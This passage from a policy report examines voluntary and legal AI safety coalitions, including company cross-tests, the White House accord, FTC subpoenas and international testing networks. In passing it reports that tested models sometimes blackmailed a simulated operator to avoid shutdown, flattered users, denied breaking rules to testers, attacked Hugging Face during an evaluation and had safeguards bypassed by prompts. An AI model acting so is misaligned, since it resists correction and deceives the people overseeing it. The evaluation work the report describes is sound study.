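Anthropic reported that o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. When the test gave them the opportunity and a strong motive, all the models, including Anthropic's, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

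OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions first, but that their safeguards were easier to bypass with prompts than those of o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but invented facts more often. The results on scheming were mixed, and longer reasoning did not reliably make a model more honest. Mint reported in a summary of the exercise a year later that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule.

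Both companies published unflattering findings about themselves and each other, which went further than Responsible Care's members did in ten years. Because each could expect the other to publish too, neither had much to gain from smearing the other, but both may have softened their criticism. Each company also knew its own models far better than its rival's. Testers who have spent months learning how to bring out a model's best behaviour tend to rate it too favourably without meaning to, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

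But the exercise couldn't delay a release, because customers were already using all the models. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on several of the problems, but it had presumably been working on those before Anthropic's results arrived. Neither report describes a company holding back or changing a model because of what its rival found.

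In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools. It said it would still allow access for safety tests. The dispute showed how a member might penalize a commercial breach by cutting off access without ending the safety work. Anthropic could do this because it controlled both kinds of access, and only its own policy kept the safety testing going.

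### The contract they didn't sign

In September 2026, according to Mint, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding version. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would keep the data from its tests. These talks collapsed, according to Ehsan.

A contract would have let each side sue if, for example, the other used test data to improve its own products. The ban on keeping data would also have guarded against such misuse, but a tester that has deleted its records will struggle to prove a finding that the other company disputes. Nothing Mint described would have obliged either company to hold back a model that failed.

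The limit to commercial models matters more, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a rival that tested only finished products might never have seen the problem. Amodei proposes a different check, in which outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine the company's models and how it trains them, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. An evaluator with no model of its own to sell also threatens trade secrets less than a rival's engineers do, but it still depends on the company to let it in.

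### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Forum. Two of the companies that signed, Nvidia and xAI, were not among the Forum's six members.

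The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
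- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet and work out common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and, within limits, what the audit covers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a remedy Anthropic has proposed in another context, a law under which a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator.

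By Downs and colleagues' measure, the accord looks shallow. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that every frontier developer among the signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some form of board oversight, and that several had spent September asking for stricter rules than the accord's. If that is right, full compliance would change little. But the commentary may overstate how alike the companies were beforehand. A company with a small safety team and an occasional outside test would have to do more than Anthropic to meet the same four points. Even then, the accord would leave the companies free to race, a gap modeled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

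The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some, which The Standard gives from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance |

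Deadlines make it possible to identify a company that misses a commitment, and anyone will be able to ask in January whether all six have hired an auditor. But the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, or it could end up helping to write the standards it will later apply. Board committee meetings are only an aim, so a company whose committee never meets could still claim to have kept its commitment.

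The auditors' findings will go to the board. The accord doesn't require a company to publish them or show them to the other signatories, so a rival may learn that an audit took place without learning whether the company passed. The nuclear utilities' institute, by contrast, shows its grades to every chief executive in the industry. If the AI companies shared their audit findings at their regular meetings, the accord would have at least one penalty that might matter to members.

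### FINRA without the SEC

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a permanent standards body. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that they have held working-group meetings about it since July 2026. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called that month for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expects industry to provide most of the money, because the testers would need first-rate technical staff and a lot of computing power. He suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulator like FINRA, which oversees brokers.

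At first the three companies wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said he would welcome a federal framework, but that the leading developers must set up a standards body even without government support.

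The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* reports that the body would turn the companies' existing promises into specific, testable standards, and that the companies had not decided whether it would run tests itself. One argument for letting it run tests is that the government's testing centre may lack the skills and money to examine the most advanced models. Nobody has set out what the body could do to a company that fails to meet its standards.

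There are at least three designs, and they differ most in how the rules would be enforced. Hassabis wants tests before release and leaves the government's role open. The plan Google is pursuing with OpenAI and Anthropic has no government role and may have no tests of its own. Thomas wants a body modelled on FINRA, which brokers have to join and the SEC can overrule.

FINRA works mainly because membership is compulsory and the government supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer trade, but a developer that the Standards Authority expelled could keep selling its models. Like brokers, the developers would presumably pay for their own inspectors, but there would be no equivalent of the SEC to require independent directors.

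The planned authority would look more like Responsible Care in its later years, with outside certifiers but no harsher penalties. It might improve on Responsible Care by requiring a model to pass a particular test, not just checking that the company has a testing procedure. The accord's signatories could also agree to hire only auditors the authority had certified, which would at least stop them from picking whoever was easiest on them.

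Adding powers later wouldn't be simple either, because by Frazier's argument they would require more government review. A body run by three leading developers that could keep a fourth off the market would need extensive review and would also raise questions under competition law.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules, shows how competitors can affect even a promise that one company makes alone. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while less careful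 ones carried on.

That argument is reasonable for one company, but it works badly as a rule for all of them. Suppose three companies each promise to pause for safety only when they have a significant lead. At most one can have such a lead at any time, and if the race is close, none does. All three could then keep racing with inadequate safeguards, without breaking their promises.

A promise to slow down if everyone else does too has a different weakness, which is that a single refusal releases everyone from it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, notes that Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026 and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If all the developers made the same pledge and meant it, they would all slow down and none would lose ground to another. The newsletter predicts that at least one will refuse, which is probably right given that the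 developers are in several countries.

Anthropic's old pledge gave employees and journalists a plain standard to hold the company to. The weaker policy depends on the company's judgment of its own lead, and it is harder to accuse a company of misjudging that. Anthropic is also less likely to break the weaker policy, so anyone counting breaches would record the change as an improvement. Lenient critics might argue that the old pledge was never worth much if the company would have dropped it under pressure.

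In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match this. No coalition required either company to do so. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

Anthropic also delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend). It plans to try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using that model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could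 check the training dates and the exemptions if Anthropic let them see the relevant records and report what they found.

### Federal investigators read the safety claims

None of these groups has publicly punished a member for breaking a safety promise. The first serious outside pressure came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the agency opened an investigation earlier in 2026 into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as an FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

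Each of the FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic runs to more than 50 pages. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* explains that the FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has sued some for failing to take reasonable steps to secure customers' data. The FTC reportedly also plans to question senior executives under oath.

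Advertising a voluntary promise gives it some legal weight. The FTC can't make a company promise to audit its models, but if a company advertises audits it doesn't carry out, the agency may be able to treat the claim as deceptive. Similarly, a signatory that hired no auditor but told customers it met all four points of the accord could be taking a legal risk that the accord itself doesn't create. The FTC doesn't need other members to act against the company, and it doesn't matter whether the company belongs to a coalition.

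Company filings work in a similar way. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus to investors a delay of more than a month, before Amodei announced it in his essay. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, and even this writer, who is critical of Anthropic, treats the filing as a reason to believe that the company really did postpone something.

This kind of enforcement gives developers a reason to promise less, because investigators can measure a developer against exact published thresholds but not against a statement that it "takes safety seriously." The FTC can partly offset this by bringing cases over unfair practices, which don't depend on a promise, but proving that a company's precautions were unreasonable is harder when there is no agreed standard for reasonable ones.

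The inclusion of METR could also make companies warier of outside evaluators, who don't have the confidentiality that helps nuclear inspectors get frank answers. If an evaluator's notes can end up with the FTC, lawyers at A and B may tell their engineers to say as little as possible. But companies may ignore an evaluator whose findings never reach anyone with power, as the managers at Peach Bottom did. A subpoena is only a demand for information and doesn't by itself show wrongdoing by either company or METR.

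### The case for making it law

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI down. Amodei now asks for legislation with at least five parts:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models. In the summary by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*, this includes models that they train or use only internally.
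2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
5. Developers could make more capable models only as fast as their safeguards improved.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports the main reason Anthropic's head wants compulsory rules. He welcomes efforts like the White House accord, but thinks a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments. In Blomquist and colleagues' terms, he treats AI safety as a weakest-link good. On this view, a voluntary coalition would do little good however well its members behaved, because the danger would come from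 companies that left or never joined.

His own numbers show how much competition limits a company that acts alone. Anthropic is willing to try a 14-day wait by itself, but he would have the law require 60 to 90 days for every company, four to six times as long. Some of that gap may only be the usual caution about a trial. The rest looks like OpenAI's example of lead-free solder, where companies could afford a strict standard once their competitors had to meet it too.

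Under his proposal, the evaluators would come from outside the government, and companies could still do more than the law required. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and a company that had followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused. Anthropic had made a more modest proposal in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. According to The Decoder, the framework includes a report at least every six months, a 15-day deadline for notifying the government of a serious security incident, and fines for false statements. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty for false statements, and the accord has none either.

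Amodei's essay also contains part of the companies' best case for voluntary rules. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and market forces push others to copy it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This can happen within weeks, without an agreement between competitors or a majority in Congress.

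A race to the top should work best for practices that a job applicant or customer can see. An applicant can find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not whether it skipped a particular test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race for more powerful AI by competing in it, and that the "top" it sets for others to copy is still far too low. Amodei accepts the first objection, writing that being the leading company helps Anthropic raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field.

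The accord's text makes the more traditional argument that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The people who build a model know it best, and a law written in 2026 might require tests that are useless by 2028. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops, so companies could try the rules first and Congress could keep the ones that worked. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the commitments should already give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended.

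When he wrote, nobody had carried out the audits needed to judge whether that confidence is justified. An industry can win back confidence without evidence that its conduct has improved, as Responsible Care showed. If Congress uses the accord as a trial, it will need to see the auditors' findings, which the companies have not promised to share.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious for another reason. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. His argument is a reason for caution about the rules Anthropic favours, but it isn't an objection to legal rules in general. If anything, it supports having someone else write them.

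Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a better chance of legislation once the Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. President Trump has argued that strict rules would slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, so that American companies have time to be careful. An American law could stop American developers outside a coalition from free riding, but his plan for Chinese developers relies on keeping them too far behind to take advantage of the delay.

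## Coalitions of states for AI testing, existing and proposed

Amodei's plan to keep Chinese developers behind depends on other governments, because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are essential to the chip supply. Governments already cooperate on testing AI models, but their groups mostly exchange methods and require little of members. Newer proposals would reserve chips and models for members.

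### The network of government testers

In November 2024, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some already worked in pairs. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* had announced one such partnership.

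The network scored lowest for breadth among the fifteen international arrangements for governing AI compared in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). It scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. Guey and colleagues class it among the groups that admit members because they share certain values. However, the network publishes its methods, so outsiders lose less than one would expect from its score.

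In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Two leading members had already dropped it from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

The network's members have run at least three joint tests:

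| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts, performance in several languages | Institutes have to settle small details of method before they can compare scores |
| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Over 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards | Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI judges did not always agree with human reviewers |
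| Third, 2025 | A mix of open and closed models, working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Settings such as the number of attempts can change an agent's score although the model is the same |

The ten languages in the second exercise included Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu as well as English and Mandarin. An institute that tests only in English can miss that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language. Finding such gaps takes native speakers who also know how to test models, and few countries have them for ten languages. The network doesn't need threats to get members to take part, because it offers them testing they would struggle to do alone.

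But the participants wanted to improve their methods, not to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The models in the first two exercises were already public. The institutes mainly shared the kinds of information that Thurnherr ranks as easier to share, so it is unclear whether they would trust one another with test results for an unreleased model.

The network has no treaty, inspectors or fines, and no member can sanction another. A member that skips an exercise loses little beyond the chance to learn from it. For example, the United States was not among the nine participants in the third exercise and remained a member.

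### What British and American testers can do

Britain and the United States have worked together more closely. They signed a memorandum in April 2024, promising at least one joint test of a publicly available model and considering staff exchanges. Bucknall and colleagues cite the two countries' joint testing as an example of collaboration, in which governments carry out a shared task, rather than coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it separately.

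Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They assessed the models' biological and cyber abilities and how well they could write software and do AI research. On 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. The testers also found that known tricks could get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

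Neither institute could have stopped the releases. Their influence depended on the companies wanting to hear about problems, and there is some evidence that the companies do. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found a way for an attacker to take over its ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also credited the British institute with finding more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. This is the company's own account, but it describes testing that changed a product, and neither report from the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic included such a case.

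Security flaws are among the problems companies most want to fix, because customers could sue over them. A finding that a model should stay off the market for six months would be a harder test of the partnership.

### Who controls access to the models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and test it without permission. The American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way in 2025. To test a closed model, a testing institute needs the developer's agreement unless a law compels access. The developer's home government may then decide whether foreigners can have access.

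The U.S. government apparently used that power in June 2026. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, citing national security, had forced Anthropic to shut off international access to its most powerful new models, Mythos and Fable. PYMNTS is a trade publication, and its article doesn't quote an order or say whether foreign governments' testers lost access along with customers. The article appeared only days after the event, so it can't show how long the restriction lasted.

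If the report is accurate, allies lost access without breaking any safety rule. Anthropic could not protect them, since a company's contract with a foreign customer offers little protection against an order from the company's own government. Farrell and Newman described this kind of power over a chokepoint in banking. PYMNTS relays that the restriction increased European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch" while both were trying to depend less on American technology.

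Losing access to the newest models need not be disastrous for an ally's safety, since people can't easily misuse a model they can't reach. But an institute that hasn't studied those models for a few months will be less prepared when access returns, or when a foreign criminal uses one against its country. Access to an older model wouldn't help much with either problem.

The restriction also gives allies a reason to support their own developers or use Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them. This is a serious drawback for a coalition that wants to reward members with access, and it would remain even if the restriction were brief.

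### The Paris call

In November 2026, France brought together about fifty political leaders, company heads, researchers and others, some of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the signatories from a Canadian government statement:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
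- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society organisations: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the call. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are not among the six signatories either, though their leaders took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary. The call therefore lacks the two leading AI powers, as well as Britain and Japan, which have well-regarded testing institutes.

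The fullest account of the commitments is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French government statement. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models, building on the institutes' network. The framework would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on losing control of AI systems. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a single public collection, and to improve early warnings about serious incidents.

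The developers promised to disclose their models' known abilities, limits and risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways to shut them down. The governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Policymakers also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. That last promise could be important, because a developer that had to pay for damage abroad would have a reason to test carefully whether or not it belonged to a coalition.

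Nobody has said what happens to a signatory that does none of this. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French statement gives neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. Any state or company can sign the call and anyone could read the public collection of results, so exclusion can't easily serve as a penalty, and the call is not a closed coalition by this report's definition.

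The public collection would still provide some monitoring, since journalists would notice if, for example, OpenAI published test results for one model and none for the next. But a company could call its worst results sensitive, and the more dangerous an ability is, the more convincing that claim will be. Somebody other than the developer would need to decide what counts as sensitive.

American companies signed although their government did not. OpenAI could therefore promise to let French experts evaluate its models and then find that the US government forbids this, as it had apparently forbidden foreign access to Anthropic's models five months earlier.

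The National reports that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". As of early December, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had not said what members would have to do. Japan may be reluctant to accept a single set of rules. After the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models.

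### China's organisation and its open door

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the number of signatories to at least 37.

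Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founders of WAICO as countries of the Global South, though the label fits Russia and Serbia poorly. Researchers at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, warn that other European states could follow Serbia in joining, although they consider China's leadership in AI governance more an aspiration than a fact so far. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, notes that the United States, the EU's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia are not among the founders.

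Any state can join WAICO, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A council of members makes the decisions, a secretariat carries them out, and other states can attend as observers. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that open membership distinguishes WAICO from Western groups, which require members to share certain values before joining.

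To compare the purposes of the fifteen arrangements, the researchers scored how strongly each founding text emphasises several principles. They then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, level with a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies. The institutes' network scored −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The index does not measure conduct. WAICO's score is also based on announcements made before the signing, which tend to be more ambitious than negotiated treaties. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

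At that stage WAICO also scored only 1 out of 5 for organisation, which covers such things as a budget, a secretariat and voting rules. The founding agreement has since added some of what was missing, though it may not have added any safety testing. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), an account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a promise to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" but mentions no tests, inspections or penalties.

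WAICO therefore competes with Western groups more for members than at testing. Part of China's appeal is cheap technology. Chatham House gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that it says offers cutting-edge performance at a much lower price than leading American models. Anyone can download such a model, whether or not their government has joined WAICO, so China can't reserve it for members or take it back from a member that misbehaves. China could instead withhold training, data centres or cheap loans.

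Open membership has won support beyond the countries friendly to China. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xinhua is China's state news agency and chose the most favourable passages, but the remark applies equally to a bloc of democracies.

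Some states may not be able to belong to both the American and Chinese groups. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes American pressure on states to pick a side. Having to choose would leave smaller states with only one supplier, which would make them easier to lead.

### Three plans to reserve chips and models for members

The proposals for stricter coalitions differ in what they are trying to prevent, and so in whom they leave out.

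*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) summarises a coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026. Democracies would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and chipmaking technology, and restrict adversaries' access to both. At home, each government would require outside tests of powerful models and could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Membership would open to every country later, if at all.

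That same month, Amodei argued for a similar coalition at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France. He wanted it to exclude China and to cover access to the strongest models, trade in chips and components, and cooperation on cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman also took part. PYMNTS reports that the three called for American leadership, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead on standards.

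Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC. The part on record is a quotation from Altman in an OpenAI briefing. He asks for "globally accepted standards for testing" and a forum for cooperation among nations, which sounds broader than a coalition that excludes China. The executives may have agreed on less than the reports suggest.

The third proposal comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until somebody knows how to build it safely. The team thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so a member that built it first would gain nothing.

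| | Amodei's coalition of democracies | The coalition urged at the G7 | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Regulate powerful models together and keep adversaries behind | Common standards, and defence against attacks that use AI | Stop superintelligence everywhere |
| China | Outside, perhaps admitted later | Outside | Inside from early on |
| What members get | Chips and chip technology | Access to leading models, trade in chips | Supervised computing power, help with costs |
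| What outsiders face | Restricted access to chips | No such access | No chips, import bans and, if they pursue superintelligence, sabotage or seizure |

Despite these differences, all three depend on much the same argument. The members control something scarce and can agree on safety rules. Access to the scarce thing rewards members for keeping the rules, and denying it to outsiders slows them down or persuades them to join.

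### Do the members control enough?

The first premise is strongest for chips. MIRI's team describes how few companies make the essential parts. They include the Dutch firm ASML, the chip factories in Taiwan, the American firms (mainly Nvidia) that design most advanced AI chips, and the three companies in South Korea and the United States that dominate the supply of the fast memory those chips need.

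Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink over time. Members would have to gather their own chips in registered data centres and let others verify what ran there, partly to stop outsiders from renting computing power remotely.

MIRI's team concludes that no outsider could produce leading hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged to the coalition. That conclusion doesn't apply to a coalition without China, which would be the only outsider already trying to copy every step of production. MIRI's team considers China's progress slow, but China has the money and engineers to continue.

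Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes how Chinese developers have also found ways to manage a shortage of leading chips. One is to link many weaker chips together, and Huawei has designed a system that joins as many as 8,192. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. MIRI's team accepts that this could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it expects this to take an outsider with few chips many years.

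Controlling chips is also expensive for the members that make them. Amodei supports a further measure against chip sales to China, but The National reports opposition to it in the Netherlands. ASML would lose sales, while much of the benefit would go to American AI companies. COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, had trouble for the same reason. Payments to the Netherlands might help, although Nordhaus warned that bargaining over payments can break up a coalition.

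### Agreeing on rules

Democracies don't agree on AI rules just because they are democracies. The United States stayed out of the Paris call, which required little and had no penalties. Japan wants room for different approaches, and the EU has binding rules that the American president would probably reject. The institutes had to work to agree on how to score a model in their joint tests. Agreeing on what score should keep a model off the market would be much harder, because companies would lose money.

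Members arguably need only a short list of things that none of them wants, such as help with making biological weapons, and tests good enough to detect them, rather than a common law. Bucknall and colleagues cite a November 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese leaders that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It contained no tests or penalties, but it suggests that two rival governments can agree on a particular danger without sharing values.

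If rivals can agree on the worst dangers, the case for admitting only democracies is weaker. Shared values might still help with monitoring, since a free press and independent courts make cheating harder to hide. But these don't help much if the tests themselves are secret, as tests for biological weapons probably would be.

MIRI's proposed coalition requires less agreement about values but far more about the danger. It works if the United States and China both believe that superintelligence would kill their own people. If one government thinks it could control a superintelligence, it will see the agreement as a request to give up the most valuable technology in history, and the other government would know this and trust it less.

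### Access as a reward

In the formal models, a coalition can grow if it keeps enough of the benefits for its members. Chips and AI models seem well suited to this because a government can grant them, count the chips and withhold future deliveries, and losing them would hurt a state. Withholding chips also doesn't leave an outsider ignorant of a danger, as withholding a safety warning would.

But access rewards compliance only if a complying member is much more likely to keep it than a cheat. Suppose access is worth 2 a round to a small member, and following the rules lowers its payoff by 1. If every complying member has access and every cheat loses it, complying leaves the member 1 better off. Now suppose the leader also cuts off access for its own reasons, so a complying member has it only 70 per cent of the time. The leader also overlooks some breaches by useful allies, so a cheat has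 it 30 per cent of the time. Complying then raises the expected value of access by 40 per cent of 2, or 0.8, which is less than the 1 the member gives up by following the rules.

The restriction on Anthropic's models came days before the executives asked the G7 to organise a coalition around American technology, and it gave allies reason to think their access would depend on Washington's view of its own security. A coalition could adopt a written rule that a member loses access only after a vote or an independent ruling. But the United States would then have to give up a power it had just used, and a government that believed its security was at stake might break the rule anyway. Data centres on members' own territory would be harder for the United States to switch off.

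The leading state might also exempt itself from the coalition's rules. A coalition of democracies led by the United States would find it very hard to punish the release of an American model, for the reasons given in the section on blocs led by one strong state. Part of Amodei's answer is an American law that lets the government block a dangerous model, but allies would have to rely on Congress to pass it and on later governments to apply it.

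MIRI's agreement would have two leaders, each able to hurt the other, which is a better check than six small members could provide. A state that left would have 12 months to help disable its own large data centres and other assets for building superintelligence. If it raced to build superintelligence after leaving, the remaining members could impose sanctions, attack its computers and finally seize or destroy hardware. This enforcement is plausible against a small state, but against a nuclear power it could fail badly and start the war the agreement was meant to avoid.

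MIRI's team explains more convincingly why small states might hesitate to join. Monitoring outsiders is a heavy burden for a small economy, especially at the beginning, when few countries share the work and most of the world is still outside. The team therefore wants the United States, China and other large economies to pay for most of the monitoring early on, as the large ally does in Olson and Zeckhauser's account of alliances. Poorer members would also get technical help.

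### Slowing rivals down or bringing them in

Shutting out a rival can weaken it or persuade it to join, and these aims require different rules. A coalition that wants new members has to tell outsiders how to qualify. In Nordhaus's climate model, any region could escape the tariff on non-members by adopting the carbon price. China could test every model thoroughly and still not qualify for a club of democracies, so a penalty on non-members gives it no reason to test.

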